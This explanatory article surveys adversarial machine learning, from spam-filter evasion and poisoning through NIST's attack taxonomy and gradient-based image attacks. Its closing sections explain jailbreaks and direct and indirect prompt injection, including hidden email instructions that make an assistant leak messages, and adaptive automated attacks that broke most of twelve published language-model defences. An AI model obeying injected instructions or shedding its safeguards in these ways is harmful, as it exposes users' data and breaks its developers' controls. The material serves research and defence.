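# Adversarial machine learning: how attacks on models are classified and where side-channel attacks fit

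## What adversarial machine learning studies

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Some attackers change a model's input, as when a spammer rewords a message until it gets past a filter. Others tamper with the training data, query a trained model until its answers reveal secret information, or take measurements of the computer it runs on. The field began with email filters in 2004 and now also covers image recognition, chatbots and software agents that act on a user's behalf.

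### A spam filter and a language model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples and not from rules that a programmer wrote out. Take a simple spam filter. Its developers collect thousands of emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and run a procedure that gives every word a number: positive if the word turns up mostly in spam, negative if it turns up mostly in ordinary mail. This procedure is training, and the numbers are the model's weights. To judge a new message, the filter adds up the weights of its words to get a total *s* and turns the total into a probability:

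p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose "free" has a weight of 1.5 and "prize" a weight of 2. A message made of those two words has s = 3.5 and p ≈ 0.97, a 97% chance of spam. That percentage is called a confidence score. Inference is running a trained model on an input to get an output, as here.

Real filters work similarly. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes one called SpamBayes, which scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, or "ham". It then compares the message's overall score with two thresholds and labels the message spam if the score is above the upper one, ham if it is below the lower one, and "unsure" if it is in between.

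A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is much larger but has the same parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes its training objective as predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The meeting is on", the model computes a confidence score for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 30% for "Monday" and almost nothing for "giraffe". The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply token by token.

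The filter computes a single sum, whereas a language model passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, each working on the results of the one before. The layers and their sizes make up the architecture, and the weights are the numbers the layers use in their calculations. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, according to *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025). Weights are decimals such as 0.6095 and −0.8295, and Vassilev points out that one can learn nothing from them alone about what the model can do. But anyone who has both the architecture and the weights, including a thief, can run the model without understanding the weights.

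### Attack and ordinary error

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". It excludes flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, and it leaves conventional attacks on the platform beneath a model to other taxonomies. Vassilev also distinguishes adversarial risk, which comes from people who set out to disrupt, evade, compromise or misuse a model, from inherent risk. Inherent risk includes failures that involve no attacker, such as a spam filter catching a job offer or a chatbot inventing a citation.

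Attacks and ordinary errors require different tests. A filter that sorts 99% of ordinary mail correctly works well for ordinary correspondents, but a spammer can keep rewriting one message until it falls among the 1% of mistakes, then send that version a million times. In the toy filter above, suppose that "agenda", "minutes", "regards" and "attached" each have a weight of −1.5. Adding three of them to "free prize" lowers s to −1 and the confidence score to 27%, which a cautious filter might label "unsure". Adding the fourth lowers the score to about 8%, and the message reaches the inbox still offering a free prize. A test on a fresh sample of everyday mail would not have revealed this weakness, because none of the senders in that sample were trying to get past the filter.

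### Threat models and security properties

A claim that a model is secure means little until someone specifies the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, can do and knows. For example, a spammer wants to get one particular advert past a filter. The spammer controls the wording of the message and may also have a test account that shows which versions arrive. The spammer may know only the results of those tests or may have obtained all the filter's weights. Researchers call an attack with full knowledge of the model white-box, and one with little or no knowledge beyond the ordinary interface black-box.

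Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and consider black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they show how a defence performs against the strongest possible attacker. A defence that works only while attackers don't know its details may fail once those details become known.

Attackers' goals fall under three properties long used in computer security. Integrity means that the system gives the outputs it should, and a spammer violates it by getting an advert into the inbox. Availability means that legitimate users can get timely and reliable service. Huang and colleagues designed an attack on availability in 2011, in which the attacker sends a victim messages that raise the spam score of every word in the dictionary once the filter has trained on them. The filter then starts to mistake genuine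 mail for spam, which makes it useless even though it still runs.

Confidentiality means keeping secrets secret. The filter's secrets include its weights and the private emails in its training data. A language model's secrets also include its users' conversations with it. Vassilev and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers tend to call all of this "privacy", while the rest of computer security calls it "confidentiality". The older term, "confidentiality", fits better because it also covers a company's weights, which are a trade secret rather than personal information.

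A side channel is an unintended signal from a running system, such as its timing, power use or packet sizes, that depends on secret data. Similarly, a neighbour can tell when a family is away by watching the electricity meter on an outside wall of their house.

### From spam filters to agents

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, dates adversarial machine learning to 2004, with attacks on spam filters. Newcomers often date it to 2014, when doctored photographs that fooled neural networks became famous, which the survey calls a misconception. In January 2004, at a spam conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming showed how one machine-learning filter could discover which words to add to a spam email so that another filter would accept it. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed the same weakness in linear classifiers, models that add up weights as the toy filter does. Two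 years later Marco Barreno and colleagues widened the question in "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?", which sorted attacks into those made during training and those made on a finished model. The first poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, come from the same period. Vassilev and colleagues list one from 2006 against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and one from 2008 against spam filters.

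For some years many researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to attack. Anyone who can see the weights of a linear filter knows which words to add. In a neural network, the effect of one change depends on the rest of the input, so the weights don't directly show which changes will work. Between 2012 and 2014 Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and others used gradients to find those changes. Developers already used gradients to adjust weights during training, but these researchers computed them for the input. Such a gradient gives, for each number in the input, how much the output would shift if that number rose slightly. The researchers then changed each pixel a little in whichever direction made the output more wrong. The model could mislabel the altered picture even when it looked unchanged to a person.

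Images then became the field's standard test case, partly because the problem was easy to state. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a typical version in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 and succeeds if the model gives the wrong label. They write that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved and that language models have made things worse. A harmful answer has no formal definition, and the attacker may type anything. Companies also change their models without announcement, so one team often cannot repeat another's test. The paper's full title includes the claim that the field "is not making any progress" on language models. Most of these problems support a narrower point, that progress is hard to measure, though researchers who cannot compare defences will also have trouble showing that they have made any.

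The target of attacks has shifted again since 2023. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers on language-model security, and people checked samples. In late 2023, 92% of the attacks aimed to make a model produce text that its developers had trained it to refuse. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 74%, while the share of attacks that hijack a connected system or tool had risen from 5% to 16%. The change is due to agents, which are language models that can browse the web or run code, so a successful attack leads to actions as well as text. Some agents now control robots, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists one paper on attacks against them from 2022, 21 from 2025, and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026.

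### The size of the field

NIST reports more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024 on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. Vassilev presents the figure as the result of a search, so it depends on the search terms and on how closely a paper must relate to the subject to be counted.

Others have defined the field's scope differently. Carlini (2018) links to an unfiltered list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. For The Next Web's *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* (2021), Ben Dickson searched arXiv abstracts for "adversarial attacks" and "adversarial examples". Carlini and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to pick out relevant papers from a set of 612,495.

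The broadest count of the field comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University. Its *adversarial machine learning* page, which breaks the field down by country, lists 8,984 articles by authors at Chinese institutions. ETO puts these at 27% of the world's output, which implies a total of about 33,000 articles.

| Who counted | Period | What the count includes | Papers |
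|---|---|---|---|
| *Wild Patterns* | Two years to December 2017 | arXiv papers on the subject | More than 150 |
| Carlini | Up to November 2019 | Adversarial-example papers, unfiltered | More than 1,000 |
| The Next Web | 2020 | arXiv abstracts with either of two phrases | About 1,100 |
| Vassilev and colleagues | 2021 to July 2024 | arXiv search results for the whole field | More than 11,354 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Ten years to early 2025 | arXiv papers possibly about adversarial examples | Just over 10,000 |
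| ETO | 2019 to 2024 | English-language articles and preprints from many sources | About 33,000 (implied) |

NIST's total averages roughly 3,200 papers a year, about three times Dickson's figure for 2020. Some of that increase must come from NIST's broader search, so the rows do not form a single growth curve. Dickson found no papers for 2014, which looks slightly too low, since a well-known paper on adversarial examples by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues dates from that year.

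ETO's total runs five months past NIST's and covers much more than arXiv. In the tool's *Documentation*, ETO's staff ask readers to treat the numbers as estimates and explain that statistical models help assign articles to topics. The tool also leaves out articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract, so China's true share is probably higher. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database, the most recent years are incomplete, and software merges duplicate records, which should keep a preprint and its journal version from counting twice. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models over the same six years, about four times as many.

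Counts that use the same method over time are better evidence of growth. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) reports a fivefold rise in publications over five years, and its chart covers 2018 to 2023. By ETO's count, annual output between 2019 and 2024 doubled in China, grew almost fivefold in India and fell by 9% in the United States. American papers still averaged more citations than Chinese papers, with 43 each compared with 26.

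*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) counts publications on a narrower topic, automated red teaming, in which software searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. There were 376 in 2022, 569 in 2023, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025. The drop in 2025 may reflect slow indexing as much as any loss of interest.

Paracha and Arshad (2024), in *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning*, analysed publications from 2000 to 2023 in Scopus, a commercial index of scholarly literature. They found that deep learning and computer vision were the most common settings for attacks. They also reported 40% more publications, but they compared 2021–2022 with 2020–2022, and because those periods overlap, it is hard to tell what grew and by how much.

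Vassilev attributes the expansion to the lack of any mathematical guarantee of security for AI algorithms. Without such a proof, each defence leads to another attack. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, points to academic incentives. Among the works cited in 16 overview papers, Zhang found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, with attacks pulling ahead from about 2016. The two explanations fit together because, without proofs, an attack paper only has to break one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it.

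## How attacks on models are classified

Classification schemes give researchers standard terms for an attacker's aims, powers and knowledge, which together make up a threat model. A three-axis scheme from 2006 is still in use, and the taxonomy NIST published in March 2025 has five dimensions.

### Three axes

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) discusses intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic and flag possible break-ins, and classifies attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves it alone and probes or analyses the learner. The second is the security violation. An integrity attack gets something hostile classified as normal (a false negative), while an availability attack causes so many errors of all kinds that the system becomes unusable. The third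 is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one particular input to indiscriminate attacks, where any error of the right kind is enough.

Two options on each of the three axes give eight classes of attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with spam. In one causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words are present cannot tell the two apart, so if it trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the pitch through. In an exploratory availability attack, the spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" field of a huge mailing, and the bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail.

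The 2010 paper also describes an attack as a game. The defender chooses a training procedure. The attacker chooses how to produce the messages that the finished filter will judge and, in a causative attack, how to tamper with the training messages too. Training then produces a filter f, and the defender's loss is

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y)

The sum runs over all the judged messages. For each message x, y is the true label, f(x) is the filter's verdict and C is the cost of that verdict. The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make, and the other two axes determine C. In an integrity attack, C is high for spam that gets through, and in an availability attack, it is high for legitimate mail that the filter blocks. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few messages, while an indiscriminate one spreads it over many.

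The 2006 axes did not cover attackers who want to learn a secret, so Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation in 2011. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a user study, still sorts attacks this way, but it describes integrity attacks as aiming for false positives, whereas the original describes them as aiming for false negatives. Which error counts as "positive" depends on which class the designer wants to flag, so it is safer to describe the error itself, as in "spam reaches the inbox".

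### NIST's five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues aim to unify earlier frameworks. They classify an attack by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Predictive systems, such as spam filters, output a label or a number. Generative systems, such as chatbots, produce text, images or other content.

The life cycle has two main stages, training and deployment, and attacks at these stages roughly correspond to Barreno's causative and exploratory attacks. Generative models are usually pre-trained on huge amounts of public data and then fine-tuned on smaller, chosen datasets. Different organisations often carry out these steps, which gives an attacker more places to interfere. NIST has no separate dimension for specificity, but the names of some classes still reflect it. Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs,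 while availability poisoning makes its output worse overall.

In NIST's classification, an attacker of a predictive system aims to break its availability, integrity or privacy. Unlike the 2006 scheme, NIST does not define integrity attacks by false negatives and availability attacks by false positives, so its definitions also cover attacks that make a chatbot write a misleading summary or slow a service down.

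Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, which is getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. A user can do little harm with a spam filter because it can only label messages, but a language model may be able to write working malware, and its developer may train it to refuse. A user who overcomes the refusal has not slowed the service or exposed a secret. They get the answer they asked for, and the harm falls on other people, although the result could also be called an integrity violation because the model no longer behaves as its developer intended. The previous edition called this class "abuse". Vassilev explained in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that the new name covers a wider range of exploits and matches other standards.

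For predictive systems, NIST lists six capabilities:

- control of training data, which means adding or changing examples that the model learns from;
- control of the model, which means changing its weights, for instance by sending malicious updates to a server that combines many participants' training;
- control of test data, which means changing the inputs that the finished model receives;
- control of source code, which means changing the learning program or a software library it relies on;
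- a limit on labels, which means that the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels;
- query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing the model's answers.

The limit on labels is a restriction on the attacker. It applies, for example, when someone uploads files to a malware database but antivirus software decides which ones to label malicious. For generative systems, NIST lists control of training data, control of the model and query access, and adds resource control, which lets an attacker change the documents or web pages that a model reads while it works.

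### White-box, grey-box and black-box

An attacker who can read the weights but not change them has knowledge of the model but no control over it. NIST's definition of white-box knowledge covers the training data, architecture, weights and any defences. White-box access is plausible because companies compress models and install them on smartphones, where an attacker may be able to reverse-engineer them (*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, 2016).

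Grey-box covers everything between white-box and black-box, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Researchers use the term inconsistently. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a grey-box attack is one that the attacker builds against one model and uses on another. Vassilev and colleagues list this technique, called transfer, among black-box methods for evasion but call it the most popular grey-box method for availability poisoning. *DAFAR* (2021), which proposes a defence against altered inputs, applies the term to an attacker who knows the model but not that the defence is in place. Many papers would call that attacker white-box. A claim that a defence resists grey-box attacks therefore means little without a list of what the attacker knew.

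### The main classes of attack

The table follows NIST's classification. Knowledge has no column because most classes have versions at several levels of knowledge.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Goal | Stage | Capability required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly | Integrity | Deployment | Control of test data, or query access |
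| Availability poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model fails broadly | Availability | Training | Control of training data |
| Targeted poisoning | Corrupts training data to change the output for a few inputs | Integrity | Training | Control of training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Plants behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | Integrity | Training and deployment | Control of training and test data, or of source code |
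| Model poisoning | Corrupts the model itself | Availability or integrity | Training | Control of the model |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that are unusually costly to process | Availability | Deployment | Query access |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Privacy | Deployment | Query access |
| Model extraction | Recovers the architecture, weights or behaviour | Privacy | Deployment | Query access |
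| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions that override the developer's | Any of the four | Deployment | Query access |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the model will read | Availability, integrity or privacy | Deployment | Resource control |
| Jailbreaking | Words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions | Misuse | Deployment | Query access |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Trains a model further to remove its refusals | Misuse | Training | Control of the model |

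### One spam message, classified

The spammer who adds "agenda", "minutes", "regards" and "attached" to "free prize" cuts the toy filter's confidence score from 97% to about 8%. On Barreno's axes, this attack is exploratory because the filter has finished training and the message does not change its weights. It violates integrity because spam reaches the inbox. It is targeted if the spammer wants this particular advert to arrive, and indiscriminate if any of a dozen adverts would do. Barreno and colleagues put published attacks that add "good words" in the exploratory integrity class, and Huang and colleagues reported that most known attacks by real spammers belong there too.

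In NIST's terms, a spammer trying to get a message past a spam filter is attacking a predictive system at the deployment stage, and the goal is an integrity violation. The spammer controls the test data because they write the message. If they also have a test account that shows which versions arrive, they have query access too.

The level of knowledge depends on how the spammer found the four words. Trying words on the test account until a version gets through is a black-box attack. A spammer who knows that the filter adds up word weights, but not what the weights are, might borrow words from ordinary office mail, which is a grey-box attack. The attack is white-box if the spammer has a stolen copy of the weights and can look up the words that score −1.5 and use exactly as many as necessary. NIST would class all three attacks as evasion.

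Now suppose the filter retrains every night on messages users have reported as spam. Users report the advert, the filter learns that "agenda" and "minutes" appear in spam, and it starts to block real meeting invitations. If the sender wanted this to happen, perhaps to disrupt a competitor's business, the same email is a causative attack on availability. NIST would call it data poisoning, and the required capability would be control of training data. The attack's class therefore depends on what the sender wants and how the filter learns, as well as on the text of the message.

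### What a classification is for

Classifying attacks helps researchers compare results, which Vassilev and colleagues call "routinely incomparable" because papers rely on different assumptions and methods. Stating the class of an attack shows when two papers dealt with different attackers. Shared benchmarks are also needed to make their numbers comparable, since the papers may still have used different data or allowed different amounts of change to an input. The 2025 edition also gives attack classes identifiers, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, which Vassilev expects to help companies build products that check compliance. The index still needs some care, as NIST flagged an error on one of its pages in June 2025.

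Classification also helps with choosing defences. Barreno and colleagues matched defences to their classes in 2006. Against causative attacks they suggested regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated rules to the errors that training tries to reduce:

minimise Σ loss(f(x), y) + λJ(f)

J(f) measures how complicated the filter is, and λ sets how much weight that gets. A larger λ makes it harder for a few corrupted examples to bend the filter, but the filter also learns less from genuine examples. Against targeted attacks, they suggested shifting the boundary between the classes slightly at random, which makes it harder to get one exact message through but causes more mistakes on ordinary messages. Against exploratory attacks, they suggested hiding information about the filter, though they doubted how much secrecy would help. They called all of these defences speculative.

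A defense has to be matched to the specific attack, because attacks with the same broad goal can require different defenses. Membership inference and model extraction both violate privacy, but differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the output, protects only against membership inference. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it protects the training data but gives no guarantee about the model. It would therefore do little for a company worried about theft of its model's weights.

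A classification can also reveal gaps. Huang and colleagues used the axes to look beyond the exploratory attacks that spammers already favoured, and designed their dictionary attack on the training data. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning systems and suspected that attackers had easier ways to disrupt a service. They suggested that a flood of emails with images could delay everyone's mail, because some filters analysed pictures for advertising, which took much longer than reading text. NIST now calls this kind of attack an energy-latency attack, and researchers have developed examples against neural networks for images and language. NIST's six capabilities still leave a gap, because none covers measuring the computer that runs a model, as side-channel attacks do.

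### Attacks that fit several classes

Prompt injection is hard to classify because its name describes a method, while NIST's main categories are based on the attacker's goals. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant forward private messages, which violates privacy, or give the user a false summary, which violates integrity. The instructions might also send the assistant into a long, pointless task, which violates availability. NIST therefore lists prompt injection under every goal it can serve, so readers can learn little from the label about what is at stake in a particular case.

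Some newer schemes avoid the problem by organising attacks differently. *SoK* (2026) presents PIAtlas, a catalogue that classifies prompt injections by technique, such as role-play or invisible characters, rather than by the attacker's goal or the delivery route. This makes it easier to see whether a defence has been tested against a wide range of techniques, but a company that wants to know how much damage an attack could do still needs to consider the attacker's goals. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection as the first of seven steps in a longer attack. After gaining access, the attacker overcomes the model's restrictions, gathers information, secures a lasting foothold, sets up remote control, spreads to other systems or users, and finally carries out the aim. The paper presents this sequence as an aid to thinking and acknowledges that the boundaries between steps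 are not always sharp.

Older kinds of attack can also span several classes. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards another attack. For example, a spammer might query a filter until they can build a close copy from its answers, then use the copy's weights to choose words that get an advert past the original. The spammer starts with black-box model extraction, which violates privacy, and ends with evasion, which violates integrity and uses knowledge gained from the extraction.

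## Attacks that change the input or the training data

With models larger than the toy spam filter, attackers have to compute or search for the right change to an input. They can also tamper with the training data so that the trained model has the weakness they want.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. In evasion, the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to make the loss as large as possible:

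maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph's brightness values, y is its correct label, f is the model and L is the loss. The attacker chooses δ, the change to each value, and ε is the largest change allowed. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if the model mislabels it. The limit keeps the altered photograph looking like the original, so that a wrong label counts as the model's mistake. Without it, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, minimises the loss for that label instead.

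Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem approximately in one step, with the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so each input value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

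Take a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Like the toy spam filter, it adds up the weighted inputs to get a score s and turns the score into a probability. Suppose a picture of a cat has s = 1, which gives a 73% chance of "cat". The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change takes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 off the score, and together they take off

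1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2

The score falls to −1 and the probability of "cat" to 27%, although no input has changed by more than 2% of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.06. The attacker's changes all lower the score, so their combined effect grows with the number of inputs. A fairly small colour photograph has 150,528 inputs, and with weights of the same size the score would shift by about 300.

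For a linear classifier, one step gives the most damaging change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range, but people could still read the digits easily.

In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes. Attackers therefore take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time:

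δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ), y)))

The step size is α, and "clip" cuts any change larger than ε back to that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, starting from a small random change. Eight such steps can move a pixel across the whole permitted range, so the attack can reverse a pixel's change if the first gradient was misleading.

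The attack also works with physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. These changes have to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting, so attackers usually make them large enough to see. Researchers have also altered a recording so that it sounded almost the same to a listener, but a speech-recognition model transcribed it as any text they chose.

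### Why small changes work

Researchers still disagree about why neural networks have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so many tiny changes to an input can add up, as in the example above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation, that the network behaves as a single linear function all the way from the original input to the adversarial example. It found that the two inputs lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

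In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation. They sampled colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each made up of 3,072 numbers, that a standard network assigned to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. These pictures varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. Many of the sampled pictures look like noise to a person. In their account, the network's "cat" region fills so much of the space of possible pictures that almost any picture lies close to it, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

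The team then compared 18 networks and found that those with smaller regions were more robust. This correlation doesn't prove that shrinking the regions would make a network robust. But the explanation doesn't depend on linearity, so it avoids the problem the 2019 test exposed.

### Attacks without the weights

Computing the gradient exactly requires the weights, but an attacker who can only submit inputs can estimate it from the answers:

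∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

The term h·eᵢ means a small change h to input i alone. In the linear classifier above, if raising one input by 0.01 raises the score by 0.001, that input's weight is 0.1. The formula takes two queries per input, or 6,144 to estimate one gradient for a 32-by-32 colour picture. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many inputs at once in random patterns. The estimate needs confidence scores. Vassilev and colleagues note that networks remain vulnerable even when the attacker sees only the final label, though each answer then gives less information.

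Another way is to train or download a substitute model that does the same job, compute adversarial examples with its gradients, and submit them to the target. This is called transfer, and it works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. In one of the digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, examples computed on one network caused a 40.9% error rate on another. An attacker without a suitable substitute can build one from the target's outputs, which is a form of model extraction.

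### Adversarial training and its limits

The best-established defence for image classifiers is to attack the model while it is still learning. Developers compute an adversarial example for each training picture and train the model to give it the correct label:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ. The worst change δ depends on the weights, so it was not obvious that the two steps could be combined. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justified the method with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. Under the theorem's smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction for changing the weights that reduces the worst-case loss.

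In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier using the one-step attack, which cut its error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbation. The adversarially trained network still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%.

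Progress since then has been slow. Researchers measure it by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly for every change within the limit. They can't try every change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that the model still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound, because a better attack might make the model mislabel some of those pictures.

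The best classifiers correctly label almost 100% of the unaltered test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy on pictures altered by an attack, called robust accuracy, is much lower. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, three points above the previous record, after training on 300 million synthetic pictures. Computing a ten-step attack for every picture makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. They predicted from models of many sizes that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much data and computing power developers used. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. These forecasts apply to the training methods of the time, and a better method could exceed the predicted limit or need less computation.

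In a small trial in the same study, people agreed with the original labels on only about 90% of the attacked pictures. Changes within the limit had altered the other tiny pictures so much that their labels no longer fit. Part of the gap between 74% and 100% therefore cannot be closed, but people still did much better than the best model.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues list two other promising approaches. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and can guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the result, but it also reduces accuracy somewhat. Formal verification proves mathematically that the model's output stays correct, but it requires a great deal of computation for large networks.

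### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers of language models also change the input, but they write text instead of adjusting pixels. A jailbreak gets around the model's trained refusals, while a direct prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions. For example, a direct injection might get a shop's chatbot to ignore a rule that it discuss only orders. Both attacks come from the user. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in an email, web page or file, and the user may never see it.

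Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and relies on its training to treat them differently. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the usual remedy, an instruction hierarchy. Developers label each part of the input with its source and train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a retrieved document.

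Adversarial text is harder to search for than adversarial images because a pixel can become 2% brighter, but there is no token 2% of the way from "Monday" to "Tuesday". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for them. But the gradient rarely leads to the numbers of a real token, and the nearest real token may have quite a different effect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite a well-known gradient attack that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of 20 tokens. They consider such methods unreliable and recommend searching over the text itself, for example by having a language model rewrite earlier attempts.

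For text, there is no obvious limit on how far an attack can change the input, since a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but another model often has to classify whether an answer is harmful, and that model may also be fooled.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences have failed soon after publication because their designers tested them only against weak attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions argued that researchers working on language models were repeating this mistake. Most papers tested a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence.

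The team chose the kind of attack most likely to work against each of 12 published defences. In its automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrote the most successful candidates. In the reinforcement-learning version, the scores also updated the weights of the model that wrote the attacks.

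| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Succeeded in every case |
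| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

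Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers, who collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

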